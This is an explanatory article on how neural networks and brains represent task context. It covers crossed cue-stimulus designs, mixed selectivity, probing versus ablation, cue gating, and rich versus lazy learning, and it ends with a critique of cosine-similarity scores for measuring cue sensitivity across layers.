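# How neural networks represent task context: finding and comparing cue-sensitive units across layers

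## Task cues, stimuli and hidden layers

A neural network can learn several tasks that use the same inputs. Given a picture of a red circle, it may have to report the colour on one occasion and the shape on another. The picture does not show which answer is right, so the network also needs a signal of which task applies, and that signal has to affect how it computes the answer. The task that applies at a given moment is called the task context. Psychologists, neuroscientists and people who study the internals of language models investigate where a network represents the task context, which components carry this information, and whether the network's output depends on it.

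### A network with a stimulus and a cue

An artificial neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies the activation of every unit in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function:

activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + bias)

A common choice for f is the logistic function, which maps any total into the range from 0 to 1. Another is the rectified linear function (ReLU), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a hidden layer's activity is the list of its units' activations for a given input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct, but it doesn't assign a role to any particular hidden unit, so researchers have to measure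 what each unit responds to.

Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026), in *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, built a case small enough to follow in full. The stimulus is a coloured shape, red or blue, triangle or circle, which makes four stimuli. Four binary inputs describe it: [1,0,1,0] stands for a red triangle and [0,1,1,0] for a blue one. Four more inputs hold the task cue, [1,1,0,0] for "judge the colour" and [0,0,1,1] for "judge the shape". (Their full design has a second cue, which selects the finger that responds. The colour-or-shape cue is enough for present purposes.)

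Suppose that the correct response is the left button for red and for triangle, and the right button for blue and for circle. The answer for a red triangle is then left under either cue, and the answer for a blue circle is right. The answer changes with the cue only for a red circle or a blue triangle. A network whose output never varied with the cue could therefore still be correct in six of the eight combinations of stimulus and cue, or 75 per cent, so a fairly high overall score is weak evidence that a network has learned to switch.

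Task context can also come from sources other than a cue. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to judge either the colour or the shape of an image. They changed the task without announcing the new one, so the monkeys had to work it out from which responses earned a reward. All five brain regions in the study carried information about the current task throughout the trial.

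A prompt to a large language model may name the task, or it may contain in-context examples, a few solved cases from which the model has to infer the task. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector of activity for each token. Every layer adds its result to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, for instance from the examples in a prompt to the place where the answer begins.

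### Where the question came from

In the Stroop task, people see colour words in coloured ink. Naming the ink takes longer when the word conflicts with it, as when GREEN appears in red, but the ink doesn't affect how fast people read the word. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) models this with a network of two pathways, one for ink colour and one for words, that meet at a shared set of response units. Two "task demand" units, one for colour naming and one for word reading, connect to the intermediate units of their own pathways. Switching one on makes its pathway more responsive. Training set the strengths of the two pathways, but Cohen et al. fixed the connections from the task demand units by hand, so they knew where the task signal entered the network.

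Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to judge either the direction of motion or the colour of the same field of moving dots. The shape and colour of the fixation point cued which one to judge. The researchers analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, which pool the activity of neighbouring neurons, from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex. Single neurons were hard to label because their firing varied with the monkey's choice, the context, the motion and the colour all at once, and the neurons that varied with only one of these formed no separate group. Across the whole population, the four variables could be separated cleanly in one monkey, but colour and choice could not in the other.

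Mante and colleagues also looked for early gating, the filtering out of irrelevant input before it reaches the decision-making circuit, and found no evidence of it. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* cites studies on both sides and treats the question as still open.

### Every stimulus under every cue

Mante and colleagues used the same dots in both contexts, and Zhang and colleagues presented all four coloured shapes under each task. Both studies used a crossed design, in which every stimulus appears with every cue.

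Unless the same stimulus appears under both cues, the effect of the cue cannot be separated from the effect of the stimulus. For example, an experimenter might show only red triangles with the colour cue and only blue circles with the shape cue. If a hidden unit has an activation of 0.8 in the first condition and 0.2 in the second, it may be responding to the cue, to red, to triangles, or to some mixture of these. The difference of 0.6 is the sum of the cue effect and the stimulus effect, and more trials of the same kind would only measure that sum more precisely. If the red triangle is shown under both cues, the stimulus stays constant, so any remaining difference in activation is due to the cue.

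Real data sets can lack some combinations of conditions. Cohen and colleagues trained their Stroop network on four patterns: two colours with the colour-naming unit on, and two words with the word-reading unit on. Someone who recorded the intermediate units on only those patterns could not separate the effects of task and stimulus. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, had a similar problem in a memory experiment in which a second stimulus either matched the location of the first or did not. The non-matching stimuli always appeared at one reference location, so the researchers could not measure how a neuron's response to them varied with location, and left them out of the analysis.

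Crossing cues with stimuli separates the cue from the stimulus, but it does not separate the task from the cue's appearance. A neuron that fires more in the motion context of Mante's experiment might be responding to the appearance of the fixation point. Using two different cues for each task would address this, as does an experiment like that of Tafazoli and colleagues, which shows no cue on the screen.

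### Main effects, interactions and mixed selectivity

With a crossed design, a unit's activation under cue c and stimulus s splits into four parts:

a(c, s) = average + cue part(c) + stimulus part(s) + interaction(c, s)

The average is the unit's mean activation over all conditions. The cue part is its mean activation under that cue, over all stimuli, minus the average. The cue main effect is how much the cue part differs between cues. The stimulus part is the unit's mean activation for that stimulus, over all cues, minus the average. The rest of the unit's activation is the cue-stimulus interaction, which is zero in every condition when changing the cue shifts the unit's response by the same amount for every stimulus. Five invented units illustrate the possibilities, using two of the four stimuli.

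| Unit | Colour cue, red triangle | Colour cue, blue triangle | Shape cue, red triangle | Shape cue, blue triangle | What the activation depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | stimulus only |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | cue only |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | both, with no interaction |
| D | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | both main effects and an interaction |
| E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | interaction only |

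Unit D distinguishes red from blue when colour is the task and is inactive otherwise. Its average activity is 0.25, the colour cue adds 0.25 and the red triangle adds 0.15, which gives 0.65 for a red triangle under the colour cue. The actual value is 0.8, so the interaction in that cell is 0.15. Unit E's response to each stimulus changes completely with the cue, but its mean is 0.5 under both cues, so a search for units whose average activity differs between tasks would miss it.

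Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) describe neurons in prefrontal cortex that are tuned to mixtures of several task-related variables, and call this property mixed selectivity (*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*). Units C, D and E all have mixed selectivity. Dang and colleagues call it linear if the neuron has two main effects and no interaction, and nonlinear if the neuron has an interaction.

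The division matters because no network of this kind can perform both tasks without interactions. Suppose no unit in the last hidden layer had an interaction. The output units only add up weighted activations, so the difference between the "left" and "right" outputs would also be a cue part plus a stimulus part. The correct response to the red circle is "left" under the colour cue and "right" under the shape cue, so the colour cue would have to favour "left" more than the shape cue does. For the blue triangle, the reverse would have to be true. Both conditions cannot hold, so at least one unit in that layer must respond to the stimulus differently depending on the cue.

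It is less clear how common such neurons are in brains. Dang and colleagues found a significant interaction in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7 per cent) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4 per cent). Their significance threshold was 0.05, so chance alone would produce about 5 per cent, and the parietal figure is no higher than that. Their two factors were the location of the stimulus and the phase of the trial in which it appeared, so the results provide little evidence about cues that switch between tasks.

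### Three meanings of "the layer encodes the task"

The statement that a hidden layer encodes the task can stand for any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of test:

- An observer can read the task from the layer's activity. The test is a probe, a simple classifier that receives the activity and has to name the task.
- The layer's response to a given stimulus depends on the cue. The test is to hold the stimulus fixed, change the cue and compare the activity.
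- The network's behaviour relies on the task information in the layer. The test is an intervention such as ablation, which removes part of the activity and measures what happens to performance.

If a probe reliably identifies the task in a crossed design, the response to at least some stimuli must depend on the cue, since nothing else differs between the two sets of inputs. In an uncrossed design, the probe may be relying on differences between the stimuli instead. A unit's response can also depend on the cue without revealing the task. Unit E changes with the cue for both stimuli, but a value of 0.8 is equally likely under either task, so no probe could identify the task from that unit alone. Units E and A together determine the task, because A encodes the colour, but a probe can identify it only by combining the two values nonlinearly.

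In *Use and usability*, a review of what different fields mean by "representation", Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish carrying information from carrying it in a usable format, which researchers usually take to mean that a linear classifier can extract it. They give the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of an object but in a form that needs much further processing. They also distinguish usability from actual use, since a state may hold relevant information in a usable format and have no effect on behaviour.

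Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also distinguish information that is present from information that later computation uses. They recommend changing or removing the information to see whether later computation changes as predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a gap between the two in image networks that count objects, which split a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens that covered the objects, but replacing their activity with activity from another picture no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count. The variable was a count and not a task, but for tasks too, a probe score, whether high or low, does not settle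 what the network uses.

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, gathered all three kinds of evidence from one small network. It had a single hidden layer and classified images of blurred blobs by horizontal position in one context and by vertical position in the other. When training started from small weights, the two contexts occupied separate regions of the hidden layer's activity, and up to about 60 per cent of the hidden units responded under only one task. Silencing those task-specific units cut accuracy to about 70 per cent, roughly what a single rule applied in both contexts would achieve. Silencing the units that responded under both tasks did not reduce accuracy. Networks that started from large weights also kept the contexts apart in their activity, but silencing either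 group of units had about the same effect.

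## How a trained network uses a cue to switch tasks

A cue can switch a network from one task to another by shutting off the hidden units that carry the irrelevant feature. This mechanism is called gating, and a network with five hidden units is enough to demonstrate it.

### The example network

Let c stand for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and s for shape (+1 for triangle, −1 for circle). Two further inputs hold the cue: gC is 1 when the task is to judge the colour and 0 otherwise, and gS is 1 when the task is to judge the shape and 0 otherwise. The hidden units are:

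h1 = ReLU(c + gC − gS)
h2 = ReLU(−c + gC − gS)
h3 = ReLU(s + gS − gC)
h4 = ReLU(−s + gS − gC)
h5 = ReLU(c + s)

The response layer combines the first four and passes the total to two response units:

y = h1 − h2 + h3 − h4
r+ = ReLU(y)
r− = ReLU(−y)

An active r+ means "press left" and an active r− means "press right". As before, left is correct for red and for triangle, and right is correct for blue and for circle.

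The correct response to the red circle, with c = 1 and s = −1, differs between the two tasks. Under the colour cue, h1 receives 1 + 1 = 2, h2 receives −1 + 1 = 0, h3 receives −1 − 1 = −2 and h4 receives 1 − 1 = 0. After the ReLU only h1 is active, so y = 2 and the response is left. Under the shape cue, h1 receives 0, h2 receives −2, h3 receives 0 and h4 receives 2. Only h4 is active after the ReLU, so y = −2 and the response is right.

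| Cue | Stimulus | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 | y | r+ | r− | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red triangle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | left |
| Colour | Red circle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | left |
| Colour | Blue triangle | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | right |
| Colour | Blue circle | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | right |
| Shape | Red triangle | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | left |
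| Shape | Red circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | right |
| Shape | Blue triangle | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | left |
| Shape | Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | right |

All eight responses are correct. The colour cue adds 1 to the input of h1 and h2 and subtracts 1 from the input of h3 and h4. Shape can contribute at most 1 to h3 or h4, so the subtraction keeps both at zero, and y depends on colour alone. The shape cue does the reverse. The weights are the same for both tasks, and the cue only determines which units can rise above zero.

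With no cue (gC = gS = 0), y equals c + s. The network still answers correctly for the red triangle and the blue circle, but for the red circle and the blue triangle the two features cancel and y is 0.

Gating can also be partial. Suppose the cue is weaker, so that it adds or subtracts some amount w between 0 and 1. Under the colour cue the total becomes

y = (1 + w)c + (1 − w)s

With w = 0.5, the red circle gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The response is still correct, but the irrelevant shape moves the total towards the wrong answer. In a noisy network, this would cause errors on the stimuli for which the tasks require different responses. At w = 1, the irrelevant feature has no effect on the total.

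The fifth unit, h5, receives no cue. It is active for the red triangle in both tasks and has no connection to the response layer.

### Rich and lazy training

The weights above are hand-picked. To find out what training produces, Flesch and colleagues used a network with 25 inputs for the pixels of the blob image, two inputs for the context, 100 hidden ReLU units and one output. The network had to predict a reward between −2 and 2 from the blob's horizontal or vertical position, depending on the context. They varied one setting, the spread of the initial random weights into the hidden layer, and trained 30 networks at each value.

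With a large initial spread (3.0), the hidden layer already mixes the inputs in many random ways. In this case, called lazy learning, training leaves the mixture nearly unchanged and the network mostly learns how to read the answer from it. With a small spread (0.01), the hidden layer responds very little at first, so training has to build its responses, which is called rich learning.

Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster than rich networks, but rich networks were more robust to noise in the input and had simpler activity. Flesch and colleagues measured how simple the activity was with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. Capturing 95 per cent of the variation took six directions in rich networks and nine in lazy ones. Keeping full accuracy took three directions in rich networks and eight in lazy ones.

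The two kinds of network also arranged the stimuli differently. The stimuli in each context formed a grid of five horizontal and five vertical positions. Flesch and colleagues measured the distance between the hidden activity patterns for every pair of conditions and compared these distances with the predictions of several geometric models. In lazy networks, the activity kept the shape of the grid in both contexts, so it represented both positions regardless of which one mattered for the task. In rich networks, each grid collapsed along its irrelevant dimension, leaving roughly two lines, one for each task, at right angles to each other. The researchers call this arrangement orthogonal.

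Units h1 to h4 of the example network are a pure case of the orthogonal arrangement. Under the colour cue, their activity is (2, 0, 0, 0) for both red stimuli and (0, 2, 0, 0) for both blue ones, so it does not depend on shape. The difference between red and blue is (2, −2, 0, 0). Under the shape cue, the difference between triangle and circle is (0, 0, 2, −2). Multiplying these two vectors entry by entry and summing the products gives 0, so they are perpendicular.

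In a third possible arrangement, called parallel, the stimuli line up by the answer they require, along the same direction in both tasks. The total y in the example network is arranged this way, since it is 2 for "left" and −2 for "right" under either cue. In a network with one hidden layer, Flesch and colleagues could not make that layer adopt a parallel arrangement while solving the task, even when they rewarded it during training, but they could do so in a second hidden layer. They also trained deeper image networks on pictures of trees. With rich learning, the early layers had the grid, the intermediate layers the orthogonal arrangement and the deep layers the parallel one, so a result from one layer may not hold for the next. With lazy learning, no hidden layer became task-specific.

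Initial weight size is not the only factor that determines the outcome. A penalty on large weights during training pushed networks with a lazy start towards the rich solution. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* reports that recurrent networks, in which units feed back to one another, develop different task representations depending on how noisy their units are and how strongly activity is penalised. Lazy learning does not always require less training than rich learning. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), lazy networks needed a lot of training because they could not adapt their representations to the task.

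Training can also make single units more selective for context without making the layer's overall activity differ more between contexts. In *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and colleagues (2023) trained simulated circuits to sort eight stimuli into two categories, which were reversed in a second context. Several different cues stood for each context, so a unit that responded only to the appearance of one cue would score low on their measure of context selectivity. Average selectivity rose in every circuit variant they tested, but the correlation between activity patterns from different contexts rose in some variants and fell in others. The direction depended on the neurons' threshold and gain (how strongly their activity changes with input), the learning rates and the number of stimuli. The similarity of a layer's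 activity across contexts is therefore a poor guide to how selective its units are.

### Opposed cue weights

Flesch and colleagues proposed that rich networks separate the tasks the way the example network does. If the two context inputs have opposite effects on a hidden unit, the unit tends to be active in one context and silent in the other. Training then only has to connect the relevant feature to the units active in each context.

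This predicts that the two sets of cue weights should be negatively correlated across hidden units. In the example network the correlation is −1, because gS has a weight of −1 wherever gC has +1. In the trained rich networks the correlation was negative on average, most strongly among the task-specific units, and it developed during training. The remaining units had started with strong cue weights of the same sign from both contexts, and those weights stayed positively correlated. Flesch and colleagues conclude that the random starting signs probably determine whether a unit will become task-specific.

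To count as task-specific, a unit had to respond to at least some stimuli in one context and to none in the other. These units made up as much as 60 per cent of the hidden layer. Most of the other active units followed a compromise rule, adding the two positions regardless of context. Unit h5, which adds colour and shape, is a small model of these compromise units, but unlike them it has no connection to the output.

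The ablation results fit this account closely. Removing the task-specific units from rich networks caused errors on incongruent trials, where the two tasks require different answers, but did not impair performance on congruent trials, where both require the same answer. The compromise rule alone would produce this pattern. Removing only the units for one task impaired that task but not the other. The networks did not need the task-agnostic units because the output relied mainly on the task-specific ones.

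This is strong evidence about one small network with a separate input for each context. The deeper image networks, which had to extract the context from a coloured frame in the picture, developed similar arrangements, but the ablation was done only on the small network.

### Comparison with people and monkeys

Flesch and colleagues then looked for the orthogonal arrangement in brains. They taught volunteers to decide whether to plant a tree in one of two virtual gardens. Leaf density mattered in one garden and branch density in the other, and the colour of a frame showed which garden it was. Accuracy rose from 64 to 88 per cent with training, and 31 people then performed the task in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

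In parts of prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex, the orthogonal model predicted the activity patterns best. In early visual cortex, the patterns depended mostly on branch density, whichever garden the tree was in. A classifier trained to decode a feature from early visual cortex when the feature was relevant could still decode it when it was irrelevant. Classifiers could not do this reliably in the other three regions. People whose brain activity fitted the orthogonal model better also kept the two rules apart better in their choices, although the correlations were moderate (0.27 to 0.38).

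In a reanalysis of Mante and colleagues' monkey recordings, the orthogonal model fitted best in one animal, where about 65 per cent of responsive units were tuned to colour in the colour task or to motion in the motion task. A model with a single feature fitted best in the other animal.

Mante and colleagues later noticed a mistake in this reanalysis. Flesch and colleagues had switched the labels for colour and motion in the figures with monkey data, and they published a correction in December 2022. They replaced the figures and withdrew none of their conclusions, but the original version is unreliable on which of the two features dominated in either monkey.

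The human and monkey results show an arrangement like the one in rich networks, but not how the brain produces it, because nobody could inspect the cue weights or silence the task-specific neurons.

### Context without a cue

In all of these networks, part of the input gives the context. A network without such a cue has to work out the context from what came before and keep it in its own activity.

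Peck, Lu and Rissman tested this in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* (2026) with a stream of 1,600 images of 11 objects. The objects came in pairs, and most pairs depended on the context. For example, object X might come before Y in context A and before Z in context B. The context switched after every 50 pairs. Fifty people watched the stream with no cue to the context, and another fifty saw a black or white border that indicated the context.

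The object that follows X depends on the context, which can be identified from the preceding pairs because some of them occur in only one context. In the test, participants saw three pairs from one context, then the first object of a fourth pair, and chose which of two objects should follow. On direct-conflict trials, the wrong option was the object that would have been right in the other context. Both groups performed above chance in both contexts, and the border made no detectable difference, perhaps because it was too subtle.

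Peck and colleagues trained networks with 150 gated recurrent units (GRUs) on the same amount of material. A GRU's activity carries over from one step to the next, and adjustable gates control how much of the old activity remains. The networks received only the current object as input and predicted the next one, so any information about context had to come from activity left over from earlier objects.

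Success depended heavily on the range of the initial weights. The researchers drew the weights uniformly from a range centered on zero and tried eight ranges, from ±0.08 to ±1.4, training 50 networks for each. Only networks with weights drawn from the ±0.6 range beat chance on direct-conflict trials in both contexts. With the two smallest ranges, networks did very well on context B, the last one they were trained on, but on direct-conflict trials in context A they usually chose the object that belonged to context B. They had learned the associations for both contexts but failed to pick the right set.

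To see how the networks represented context, Peck and colleagues computed two indices. The sparse index is the share of hidden units whose average activity does not differ significantly between contexts, so a high value means that few units are context-sensitive. The distributed index compares whole patterns of activity:

distributed index = (within − between) / (1 − within)

"Within" is the correlation between activity patterns for objects in the same context, taken from two halves of the data, and "between" is the correlation for the same objects across contexts. If within is 0.9 and between is 0.6, the index is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. If both correlations are 0.2 lower, the difference is still 0.3, but the index falls to 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 because the patterns are less stable.

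Networks that started at ±0.6 had the highest distributed index. Across the six larger ranges, networks with a higher distributed index were more accurate on direct-conflict trials in both contexts, whereas the sparse index was significantly related to accuracy only in context B. The two indices can disagree because the sparse one uses only averages. A unit that responds to X in one context and to another object in the other can have the same average response in both contexts yet still help separate the patterns.

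The evidence for the distributed code is correlational because Peck and colleagues did not remove units or patterns to see whether the predictions failed. They also left the two smallest ranges out of the regression because the networks with those ranges had an outsized influence on it.

The result seems to conflict with that of Flesch and colleagues, whose networks formed the cleanest task representations when they started from small weights. The numbers are not directly comparable, since the networks differ in design and the researchers drew the weights from different distributions. Training time may also explain part of the gap, because rich learning is slow. Flesch and colleagues gave their networks 10,000 rounds of training with the context supplied, while Peck and colleagues gave theirs a single pass through 1,600 objects. Neither study tested this explanation.

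### Gating early or selecting late

The example network removes the irrelevant feature in its only hidden layer. A larger network, or a brain, could remove it near the input, or could carry both features forward and select between them later.

*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (Barbosa, Proville and colleagues, 2023) found signs of early gating in rats. The rats heard a sound and had to respond to either its pitch or the side it came from, depending on the context. Neurons in primary auditory cortex, an early stage of processing, encoded both features in both contexts, but when a feature was relevant, the activity also changed along an additional direction. The researchers could decode only the relevant feature from activity in prefrontal cortex.

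To explain this, Barbosa and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. They sorted its units into groups, shuffled the connection strengths within each group, and tested whether the network still worked. It worked only when they used at least three groups: one that passed on the first feature in the context where it mattered, one that did the same for the second feature, and one that the context did not affect. The context input pushed units in the first two groups onto a flat part of their input-output curve, where a stimulus has little effect. The example network uses the same principle, because a ReLU is flat below zero. In Barbosa's network, the flat part is at the top of the curve, where units are already highly active.

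This led to the prediction that real neurons that pass on a feature should fire less before the sound begins in the context where that feature matters, because they are then on the steep part of the curve. Of 130 neurons in auditory cortex, 48 fired less in the location context, 36 fired less in the pitch context and 46 showed no significant difference. The 48 that fired less in the location context passed on location more strongly in that context than randomly chosen groups of neurons did (p = 0.03), and the 36 that fired less in the pitch context showed the corresponding effect for pitch (p = 0.004). *Selective filtering of relevant sensory signals in parietal cortex* (Bassi, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs of such modulation before the stimulus in mice.

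Barbosa and colleagues suggest that prefrontal cortex stores the context and sends it back to auditory cortex. They built a two-region model by hand to show that this would work, but they had no simultaneous recordings from the two regions to test it with.

Late selection is harder to picture, because the irrelevant feature remains in the activity and yet has no effect. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* gives a simple formula for it. Let the vector i be the change in activity that a brief piece of evidence causes. Let s, the selection vector, summarise how the network's recurrent connections turn that change into movement towards one choice. Then

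effect on the choice = s · i

Suppose that the incoming signal, i, is (1, 1) in both contexts, and that s describes how the network processes it. If s is (1, 0) when the feature is relevant and (1, −1) when it is irrelevant, the effect is 1 in the first case and 1 − 1 = 0 in the second. The feature is equally easy to read from the activity in both cases. The context can therefore change the effect by acting on i, on s, or on both.

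The same study recorded from the frontal cortex of seven rats that judged either the location or the frequency of sound pulses. The recordings still showed the irrelevant feature, which is evidence against early gating. In some rats, context changed the effect of a pulse almost immediately, while in others the difference built up slowly. These neural differences predicted how strongly each rat weighted early and late pulses in its choices (r = −0.73). The recordings could not show whether the slow cases came from a change in i or in s.

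Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, question whether the visible irrelevant feature matters. They trained recurrent networks of 50 units to judge colour or motion and fitted a simple eight-node circuit to their activity, in which each context node inhibits the nodes for the irrelevant feature. When they weakened the corresponding connections from the motion context in the full network, colour began to influence the network's choices on motion trials, much as it did in the example network with a weaker cue. Every solution they found in 200 networks used some form of this suppression.

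They also trained a linear decoder to read motion from the network, and it could do so even when colour was the task. Pushing the network's activity along the decoder's direction hardly changed its choices, so the network was not using the irrelevant motion information that the decoder read. An equally strong push along the motion direction from their circuit model did change its choices.

Flesch and colleagues applied the same method to Mante's monkey recordings and found that irrelevant features were suppressed, but less strongly on trials where the monkeys made errors. They note that the result depends on timing. They analysed activity from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, and both features were still present in earlier activity. These findings weaken the case against gating in the monkeys, but they come from recordings without an intervention.

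Evidence from trained networks also can't show whether brains change s or i. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, 1,000 trained networks clustered around solutions that change s. But networks designed to change i solved the task equally well, and their activity resembled the animals' just as closely.

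## Measuring how much a layer changes when the cue changes

In the example network, the table of activations shows the effect of the cue. Larger networks have too many units to inspect this way, so researchers often reduce each layer to a single number. Zhang and colleagues used the cosine similarity between a layer's average activity under one cue and its average activity under another. This number is simple to calculate, but it depends partly on things unrelated to the cue, and it can be high even when the layer's responses change a great deal.

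### The task grid and the networks

In the full version of the experiment, each task combines a sensory cue, such as "judge the colour", with a motor cue that specifies which finger responds. With n cues of each kind, there are n² tasks, which gives 4 for n = 2, 9 for n = 3 and 16 for n = 4. Each of the n features has two values, so there are 2ⁿ stimuli. The rule that links a feature to "left" or "right" is the same for every finger.

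Each network first learned only some of the tasks in the grid. For example, it might practise colour with the index finger and shape with the middle finger, but never shape with the index finger. In the 16-task grid, the first training set contained 4, 8 or 12 tasks, which the researchers call the poor, middle and rich environments.

The study compared three kinds of network. The plain network, a multilayer perceptron, passes the cues and the stimulus together through a stack of fully connected layers. The gated network has a separate layer for the cues, Dense1, whose output splits into two components, Dense1A and Dense1B. Dense1A gates the stimulus inputs by multiplying them, and after further processing, Dense1B gates a later stage in the same way. The concatenating network has the same two components but appends them to the stimulus features as extra inputs.

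Both cues feed into all of Dense1, so the wiring does not restrict Dense1A to the sensory cue or Dense1B to the motor cue. Training determines what each component responds to.

### The cosine score and the layer profiles

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pair a trained task with an untrained task that differs in exactly one cue. For example, keep the index finger and change "judge the colour" to "judge the shape".
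2. Present the same stimuli under both tasks, 30 times each, and record every unit in every hidden layer.
3. For each layer, average the activity under each task. This gives two vectors, a and b, with one entry per unit.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of a · a. The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, so a low score means high cue sensitivity. The score is easy to misread because it is labeled "Sens" in the paper's formula.

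Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores over all suitable pairs of tasks and over 50 training runs, separately for changes of the sensory cue and of the motor cue. They define the score by averaging activity over stimuli before taking the cosine, but later describe scores "averaged across stimuli and cue pairs". Averaging over stimuli before or after taking the cosine can give very different scores, as we will see in the example network.

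In the plain network, no layer was especially sensitive to cue changes. Changing the sensory cue had a low to moderate effect throughout. Changing the motor cue had more effect in the middle and rich environments than in the poor one, but this effect was spread over the layers.

The gated network also had a weak, diffuse profile in the poor environment. But in the middle and rich environments, Dense1A responded selectively to the sensory cue and Dense1B to the motor cue, while the later layers, Dense2 and Dense3, changed little when either cue changed. The concatenating network showed the same pattern, but its Dense1A responded less strongly to the sensory cue. The researchers conclude that these two networks extract the cues early and pass the information on in a more stable form, whereas the plain network keeps the two cues entangled.

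### Testing the score on the example network

Averaged over the four stimuli, the activity of h1 to h5 is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5) under the colour cue and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.5) under the shape cue. Only h5 contributes to the dot product, which is 0.25. Each vector has a squared length of 2.25, so the score is 0.25 / 2.25 = 1/9. This is sensible for a layer in which the cue switches four of the five units.

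The response layer, by contrast, scores 1.0, the value for a layer that ignores the cue, even though its responses to the red circle and the blue triangle reverse when the cue changes. Under either cue, r+ has an activation of 2 for two of the four stimuli, so its average is 1, and the same holds for r−. The two vectors of averages are therefore identical.

Computing the cosine for each stimulus before averaging reveals the change. The cosine is 1 for the red triangle and the blue circle, and 0 for the red circle and the blue triangle, so the average is 0.5. The same procedure gives 0.125 for the hidden layer, close to the original 1/9.

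A short formula explains the difference. Let m be the layer's average activity over all conditions and k the cue part, so that the averages under the two cues are m + k and m − k. If these two vectors have the same length, then

cosine score = (|m|² − |k|²) / (|m|² + |k|²)

For the hidden layer, |m|² is 1.25 and |k|² is 1, which again gives 1/9. The cue-stimulus interaction averages to zero over the stimuli, so it does not appear in the formula. The response layer has an interaction but no cue part, so its score is 1.

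The formula also contains m, which does not depend on the cue. For the four gated units h1 to h4 alone, the averages are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the score is 0. Adding a constant baseline of 1 to each unit changes the averages to (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2) and raises the score to 8/10 = 0.8. The network still computes the same thing, because the baselines cancel in the total y.

Units with a logistic (sigmoid) function, which Zhang and colleagues used, have such a baseline because their activations always lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a change of cue moves half the units in a layer from 0.6 to 0.4 and the other half from 0.4 to 0.6. Every unit moves by a fifth of its range, but the score is 0.24 / 0.26 = 0.92.

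Centring, which means subtracting the average activity m before taking the cosine, doesn't solve this problem when there are only two conditions. It leaves k and −k, which point in opposite directions, so the score is −1 however small the effect of the cue is. If the cue has no effect, the score is undefined.

Centring needs an average over more conditions, such as all 16 tasks in the grid. If a layer's activity depended only on the sensory cue, and its four activity patterns were equally far apart, then after subtracting this average the layer would score −1/3 when the sensory cue changed and 1 when only the motor cue changed.

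### Baselines in larger networks

Large models have the same problem, and the baseline varies between layers. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.95. This would suggest the sentence hardly affects the vector, unless any two random words had a similarity of 0.99. The study therefore measured the average cosine similarity between random words in each layer and subtracted it.

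*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured the baseline in the language model GPT-2, using the average vector for each type of token. The mean of these vectors grew in length from 35 to 379 across the layers. A vector's typical distance from that mean was about 0.8 times the mean's length in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times in the last. If two vectors deviate from the mean in unrelated directions, a distance of r times its length gives a cosine of roughly 1 / (1 + r²). The expected cosine between unrelated tokens would then rise from about 0.6 to about 0.9. Raw scores would therefore make the last layer look less sensitive to almost any change.

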